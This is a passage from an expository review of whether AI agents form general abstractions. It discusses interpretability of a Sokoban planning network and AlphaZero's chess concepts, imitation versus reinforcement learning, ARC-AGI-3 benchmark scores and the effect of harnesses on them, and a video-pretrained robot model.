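The DRC network was trained on 10 by 10 boards with four boxes, and its final layers accept no other board size. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with simple readouts of the next move and left the planning layers unchanged. On a public collection of puzzles, the modified network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original limits and 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. Larger puzzles also tend to be harder, so size alone may not explain the lower success rate.

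A simpler test used long zigzag corridors. The network solved every one up to 15 by 15 but none that were 16 by 16 or larger, however much extra time it had. A person who could solve the smaller version would see that the larger one needs the same method, so this looks like a clear case of weak abstraction.

The later study found a different reason. The numbers that represent a route get weaker as the route gets longer, because training on small boards never required long routes. To simplify, suppose a signal keeps 80% of its strength with each square. After 10 squares 11% is left, and after 30 about 0.1%. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the share kept per square to 96%, which leaves 66% after 10 squares and 29% after 30.

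Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the network's plan by a constant factor, which the main text gives as 1.4 and an appendix as 1.2. Without further training, the network then solved zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 and a 40 by 40 level that it had previously failed. It failed on even larger levels, and higher factors could leave it stuck on a wrong route.

The original network therefore had a method that worked on larger boards, but its learned weights suited short distances. It would be hard to tell this failure from the lack of a general method by looking at the agent's behaviour alone. The example shows that an agent can fail on larger versions of a task even though it has the relevant concept, though other out-of-distribution failures may have other causes.

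Bush and colleagues tested the network on unusual boards, including ones with extra boxes, walls that appeared or vanished during play, or no agent. They give examples where the network still formed suitable plans.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess only by playing against itself. McGrath and colleagues examined its network without the search that normally accompanies it. They used positions from 100,000 human games to train probes for concepts that people use, such as king safety, threats and whether a player can capture the queen. Many of the concepts came from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves.

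For concepts with a numerical value, they measured how much of the variation a probe could explain:

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (c - \hat{c})^2}{\sum (c - \bar{c})^2}$$

Here *c* is the true value, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average. An *r*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and always guessing the average gives 0. Once AlphaZero had trained for 64,000 of its million steps, *r*² for Stockfish's overall score of a position was above 0.75 from the network's tenth layer onwards. Many concepts began to emerge at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave similar results.

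Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, with greater accuracy in later layers. The network had apparently learned to account for an opponent's next move. In the 12 cases where the probe most overestimated White's position relative to Stockfish's score, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search handles such exchanges separately, so its scoring formula can ignore them.

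The probes could barely read other concepts, including the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. The network may still have represented these concepts, because the probes could use only a small part of each layer and may have missed concepts spread across many squares. Threats were easiest to read in early layers and much harder to read in later ones, perhaps because the network had used and discarded the information or stored it in a more complex form.

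*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in a different network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. A network may therefore start with concepts that people recognise but choose its move using concepts that are unfamiliar to them.

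McGrath and colleagues state that their method shows correlation, not causation. AlphaZero might rely on something that usually accompanies king safety without representing king safety itself. The Sokoban studies are better evidence that an agent uses its concepts, although chess is the richer game.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have. They searched for directions in its activations that distinguished between the lines of play it chose and those it rejected. They also intervened by strengthening such directions during play to test their effect.

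A direction that separates one set of positions could do so by coincidence, so the researchers tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They trained a version of the network that lacked the concept on positions illustrating it, then checked whether it chose better moves in new positions of the same kind. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. Some of the candidates fitted only a single position.

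The filter is a useful test of abstraction because it measures whether a concept helps a learner with positions it hasn't studied. However, some of the 97.6% of candidates it rejected may never have been concepts, since a mathematical search can produce directions that don't correspond to any concept. The rejection rate therefore doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts are narrow.

Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and did better on a new set of puzzles. This suggests that AlphaZero had learned patterns general enough for strong players to pick up from examples. However, the group was small, and some of the improvement could have come from practice with this unusual type of puzzle.

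### How far the concepts reach

Shanahan and Mitchell judge a concept by how widely it applies beyond the experience that produced it. Some of these concepts do well by that standard within a single game. In Sokoban, the network's representation of a push applies to any box on any square, including in levels the network has never seen and on boards much larger than those it trained on. Ordinary deep RL can therefore form a reusable concept without a special mechanism for doing so.

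Some of this generality comes from the network's design. DRC is convolutional, so a rule learned in one corner also works in the others. Convolution doesn't generalise rules across directions in the same way, and DRC learned separate channels for up, down, left and right. A template in Shanahan and Mitchell's sense would have one rule for pushing, with a slot for the direction.

None of this shows that a concept learned in one game carries over to another. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan, but that agent learned its game separately. AlphaZero uses separately trained networks for chess, Go and shogi. Even within a single game, strong play doesn't guarantee that an agent's concepts cover every case, as the ring attacks on superhuman Go programs showed.

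The range of systems studied is also narrow. Taufeeque and colleagues note that other networks or games might lead to quite different algorithms. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) observes that most successful explanations of how networks, chiefly language models, work come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. Researchers may have found clear concepts in Sokoban partly because such concepts are easy to find in that game.

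Like Josie's concept of a journey, the Sokoban plan has a starting point, a path, obstacles and a destination. But Josie could apply her concept to an unfamiliar computer game. The network's concept is tied to boxes and targets in a grid, and for a new game the network would need at least a new way of recognising obstacles and destinations. One could test how much of the concept is reusable by keeping the planning weights fixed, training only the layers that process the screen image on another route-finding game, and comparing the result with that of a network whose planning weights are random.

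## Agents built on pretrained models

An agent that starts with random weights must work out the rules of a new game while still learning to recognise what is on the screen. A newer kind of agent starts from a network already trained on large amounts of text, images or video, often followed by reinforcement learning. The reasoning models in *Reason to Play*, which won new levels at close to a human pace, are agents of this kind.

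These agents can adapt to a new task without changing their weights. If θ stands for the weights, *o* for observations and *a* for actions, the two kinds of policy are roughly

$$\text{from scratch: } \pi_{\theta_t}(a_t \mid o_t) \qquad\qquad \text{pretrained: } \pi_{\theta}(a_t \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$$

The from-scratch agent learns by changing θ, while the pretrained agent keeps θ fixed and uses its context, which is the record of the game so far and any notes it has written. If clicking a blue square makes a wall disappear, the pretrained agent can note this and click another blue square on its next move. A from-scratch agent would usually need many such clicks before its policy changed much.

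DeepMind's agents in the second version of XLand also adapted with fixed weights, but their training tasks came from the same generator as the test tasks. A language model, by contrast, has trained mostly on material unrelated to the game it is tested on.

Shanahan and Mitchell suggested in 2022 that training on enough sequential data might produce a general ability to complete patterns. Their templates are patterns with gaps, so a network with that ability might fill the gaps without a special mechanism for binding. A pretrained agent's success would therefore be consistent with their claim that agents need general abstractions, and would suggest one way for an agent to get them.

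### Reinforcement learning or imitation

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a form of imitation, the model learns to reproduce correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and earns a reward when they are right. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) compared the two on a Llama model with 11 billion parameters.

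One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24, and the other was following directions through city streets. After training, one rule in each task changed, and the instructions included the new rule. The table gives accuracy under the new rule when the model received each task as text.

| Task | Rule in training | Rule in the test | Before further training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
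|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | Jack, queen and king all count as 10 | They count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Streets | Turn by compass direction | Turn left or right | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Imitation made the model worse at following a rule it had not practised, and in the street task the model almost lost the ability. Reinforcement learning improved performance under both new rules, though by only 3.5 points in the card game. It also needed a first round of imitation, through supervised fine-tuning, because the model's answers were otherwise too disorganised for rewards to be of much use.

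Lin and colleagues (2025) replied in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of the problem came from training instructions that never varied. A model can learn the task without using the text of a rule that is always the same. When they varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the answers, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the card game and on Sokoban. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning mostly restored abilities that imitation had weakened.

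In their reply, Lin and colleagues apply the same narrow-data explanation to a much larger network. As with the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, nothing in the imitation-trained model's training distinguished the intended rule from a simpler habit. Pretraining on a vast amount of text evidently doesn't prevent a model from learning such a habit later.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of small computer games that come with no instructions, not even a statement of how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

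The games assume only very basic knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have insides and outsides, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go", so people can't use much of what they know about ordinary video games. But human players still start with the general assumptions about objects that mattered most in the experiments by Dubey and colleagues.

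To keep the games different, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also required that random play by programs, for up to a million steps, never beat a level after the first.

The score depends on how many actions an agent needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. An agent that takes 200 actions where the baseline is 50 has a quarter of human efficiency and gets partial credit. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as the baseline. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score, however long it takes.

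This is a strict test of sample efficiency in the new game, but it belongs to the weak transfer setting because it does not count pretraining.

### The scores

An agent trained from scratch did best at first. In the summer of 2025, while the benchmark was still in development, the organisers held a contest on three hidden games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), StochasticGoose, a small convolutional network built by a team at Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%. It learned during play to predict which actions would change the screen, and explored those actions instead of choosing at random. In one of the public games, it made nearly 350 fruitless clicks before it learned what was clickable.

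StochasticGoose completed 18 levels and used 255,964 actions. An entry that combined a language model with a purpose-built rule language completed 5 levels, but it used about a sixth as many actions per completed level (11,890 in total).

When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best commercial models scored 0.26% (ARC Prize, 2026), far below the small network's 12.58% on the preview games. The games were different, so the lower score doesn't show that large language models were worse players than the small network. Random search could beat some of the preview games, and the designers had made the new ones resistant to it.

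Scores then rose quickly. The table gives results on games that the organisers do not publish. The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also lets it use its provider's features for keeping earlier reasoning.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
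| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Fable 5.2 without naming the setup, but these are evidently the adapted scores. The standard scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. A few weeks earlier, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%. By either source's figure, Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra without the adapted setup.

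GPT-6 Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted setup, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a frontier model has figured out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. This surprised the organisers, who had expected efficiency to still separate people from AI even after models could finish the games. The adapted runs still cost $17,000 to $23,000 each, while human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

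After these results, low sample efficiency is no longer a general objection to agents that contain deep networks, at least for turn-based games with fixed rules. The results provide much less evidence about deep RL from scratch.

### How much the setup contributes

The software around a model, often called a harness, passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Changing only the harness can change a model's score greatly. GPT-6 Astra gained 37 points from the adapted setup, and NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% by placing it inside an agent system called AVO.

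Part of the reason is memory. On the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the model could keep that reasoning and summarise older parts of the game instead of losing them, it completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had got past the first.

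GPT-6 Astra's scores at different settings also suggest that memory matters. With reasoning effort set to "none", the model scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. Long deliberation before each move apparently mattered much less than being able to build on earlier work.

Neither feature gives the model any information about the games. Human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so in this respect the adapted setup makes the comparison with people fairer. ARC Prize defends the standard setup by saying that it treats all providers alike. That is a good reason to use it to rank models, but not to treat a low score as evidence that a model can't form the right concept.

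Other harnesses supply more than memory. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe one called Schema, which makes a model proceed in stages:

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action will change those properties.
3. It checks the program against everything that has happened in the game so far, and revises it when a prediction fails.
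4. It plans inside the program and carries out the plan.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without Schema and 95.35% with it. The weights were the same, but Schema reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. Schema's steps closely resemble EMPA's, except that a Schema program can describe any rule the model thinks of, not just those on a list supplied in advance. But people still told the model to look for objects and mechanisms, which is advice about how to form abstractions.

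So scaffolding has a large effect on scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. Scores on the standard setup, which gives every provider's model the same minimal interface, rose from under 1% to about 80% in eight months. Results from the open competition, where entrants had to run their agents offline on limited hardware, also support this. The team from Tufa Labs that had won the preview with a network trained from scratch returned with The Duck, an agent built on an open language model with 27 billion parameters. ARC Prize reports that The Duck won the first milestone prize, and that the team credited better base models and the use of images for its gains. The team's hand-designed tools made the model play worse. The third-placed entry had an elaborate system for proposing and comparing actions, but its best run had that system switched off.

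In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests hypotheses about a game in short bursts of actions, then records in files which rules it has confirmed or ruled out. It does not train weights on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design, training and computing rather than to any single one.

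With the same weights that officially scored 7.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol could infer the rules of nearly all the public games when it had a way to keep and test its ideas. This is the most useful fact here for the question of abstraction, because in July the official score looked like a clear failure to generalise. Similarly, the Sokoban network that failed in long corridors had a suitable method, but it broke down for a different reason.

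### What the notes contain

GPT-6 Astra's notes give some idea of what it carried from one move to the next. In one game, it recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several coloured mechanisms, then wrote a plan in its own shorthand, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. The plan separates the operations from the objects they apply to, which looks much like filling the slots of a general rule.

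In the standard setup, the model's earlier reasoning was not kept between requests, so it could carry forward what it had worked out about the game only through these notes. This avoids part of the usual problem with reading a network's stated reasoning, which is that the reasoning may have little to do with how the network acts.

When GPT-6 Astra could also run code, it wrote software for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, then modelled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these runs as the combined performance of the model and its software.

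Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed the notes as vindication of his long campaign for symbolic world models. He also said the key question was how robust they were, since nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked. Garnelo and colleagues had proposed a hybrid of neural network and symbols in 2016. GPT-6 Astra writes its own symbols, in a form suited to the game.

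### Abstraction or coverage

Pretraining may have given these models general abstractions. It may also have covered so many similar tasks that no game is really new to them. This second possibility is the coverage explanation for agents trained on many levels, applied on a much larger scale.

The foundation took the coverage view in its own paper in March. It argued that reasoning models can automate a domain only if the underlying model already knows enough about the domain and the domain provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. It said that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

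The *ARC-AGI-3* paper's best evidence came from the earlier ARC grid puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's colour code. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training. The paper also describes how a developer could cover a whole type of puzzle. A model generates new puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, repeating this until it has covered millions of cases.

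ARC-AGI-3 was supposed to be much harder to cover in training, but within six months GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on games it had never seen. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against the argument that reasoning models are limited to familiar domains. If that were true and these games were unfamiliar, the models should have kept failing.

Defenders of the coverage view can reply that the games were no longer unfamiliar. Public examples had been available since March, and a developer could have built thousands of similar games and used them for reinforcement learning. When Claude Opus 5's score jumped to 30%, The Decoder suggested that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible reasons, although Anthropic had not explained the gain. The games also meet the feedback condition, because each has a definite winning state.

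The test for novelty doesn't settle this because it compares programs for whole games. Two games can require quite different programs and still share parts, such as a key that opens a door or a piece that slides until it hits a wall. A model that had practised all the parts would still have to discover which ones were present and how they fitted together. The drones that Green and colleagues trained did something comparable when they flew unseen tracks made of familiar turns. But a drone can see the next gate, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to find out by experiment what the pieces do, which takes more abstraction than recognising a familiar turn.

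Two models with similar scores on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which are still grids, scored very differently on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%. If a single general ability to form abstractions determined performance on both tests, the gap on ARC-AGI-3 should be much smaller. Some of the difference may come from the setup, and the games also require exploration and memory. Practice on interactive tasks would also explain it. In any case, a model that can infer a rule from given examples won't necessarily be good at finding the examples itself.

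Pretraining isn't necessary for moderate success on the static grids of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The winning entry scored 91.25% on the private leaderboard.

*Learn2Play Bench*, published in October 2026, tested more directly whether agents carry rules over to new situations. The best agent's score peaked at 80.1, compared with 84.3 for the strongest group of human players, but the agent's average was higher. Agents learned more slowly when the visible situation changed but the rules stayed the same.

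An agent that has learned a rule independently of a game's appearance should lose little when only the appearance changes. The slower learning therefore suggests that part of what the pretrained agents had learned was tied to how the game looked, as it was for the agents in the Atari games that Blüml and colleagues altered. Slowing down is still a considerable improvement on many of those Atari agents, whose performance collapsed. Weak abstraction may not explain all of the slowing, because a new layout requires a new plan even from a player who knows the rules perfectly.

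Coverage and abstraction probably both contribute to the published scores. Training on enough games with keys, switches and sliding pieces probably leads a model to form concepts of them, but it also makes the next game less novel. The two effects can't be separated using the published scores, because developers don't disclose what their models trained on. Comparing a family of open models trained with and without interactive games would be much more informative than another score of 99%.

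### Robots that learn from video

Many recent robot policies start from a network pretrained on images and text, which researchers then train to output movements. These vision-language-action models recognise many things by name, but often can't carry out a motion that was absent from their robot data. Text contains a lot of information about what people do with objects but rather little about how the objects move.

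*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (February 2026) presents DreamZero, a robot model that NVIDIA researchers built on a pretrained video generator with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero learns to predict the next stretch of video and the robot's actions together, so the robot in effect moves to match a predicted video of the task being done. The researchers made the model fast enough to update its actions seven times a second.

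In tests on real robots, DreamZero generalised to new tasks and surroundings more than twice as well as the best vision-language-action models. Using 10 to 20 minutes of video of another robot or a person doing a task, with no record of the motor commands, raised its performance on unseen tasks by over 42% in relative terms. With 30 minutes of unstructured practice data, the model could also control a different type of robot while keeping its ability to attempt new tasks.

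DreamZero's weights were updated to learn from these videos and to control the new robot, whereas a language model playing ARC-AGI-3 keeps its weights fixed. But DreamZero learned from so little data that the results are still good evidence of transfer. Twenty minutes of video is very little from which to learn how objects behave, so most of what it needed to know about the motion must have come from its earlier training.

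Lake and colleagues thought deep RL agents lacked intuitive physics, among other things, and video seems a good source of it. It is much less certain that DreamZero has also formed concepts in Shanahan and Mitchell's sense. Their pillar task was informative because the competition agents had probably never encountered a box knocking food off a post. But if a model is pretrained on huge amounts of video, its training videos very likely show objects falling off shelves, tables and walls after being bumped. If such a model pushed the box into the pillar, it might be combining two concepts for the first time, or it might be continuing a kind of scene that appeared many times in its training data.
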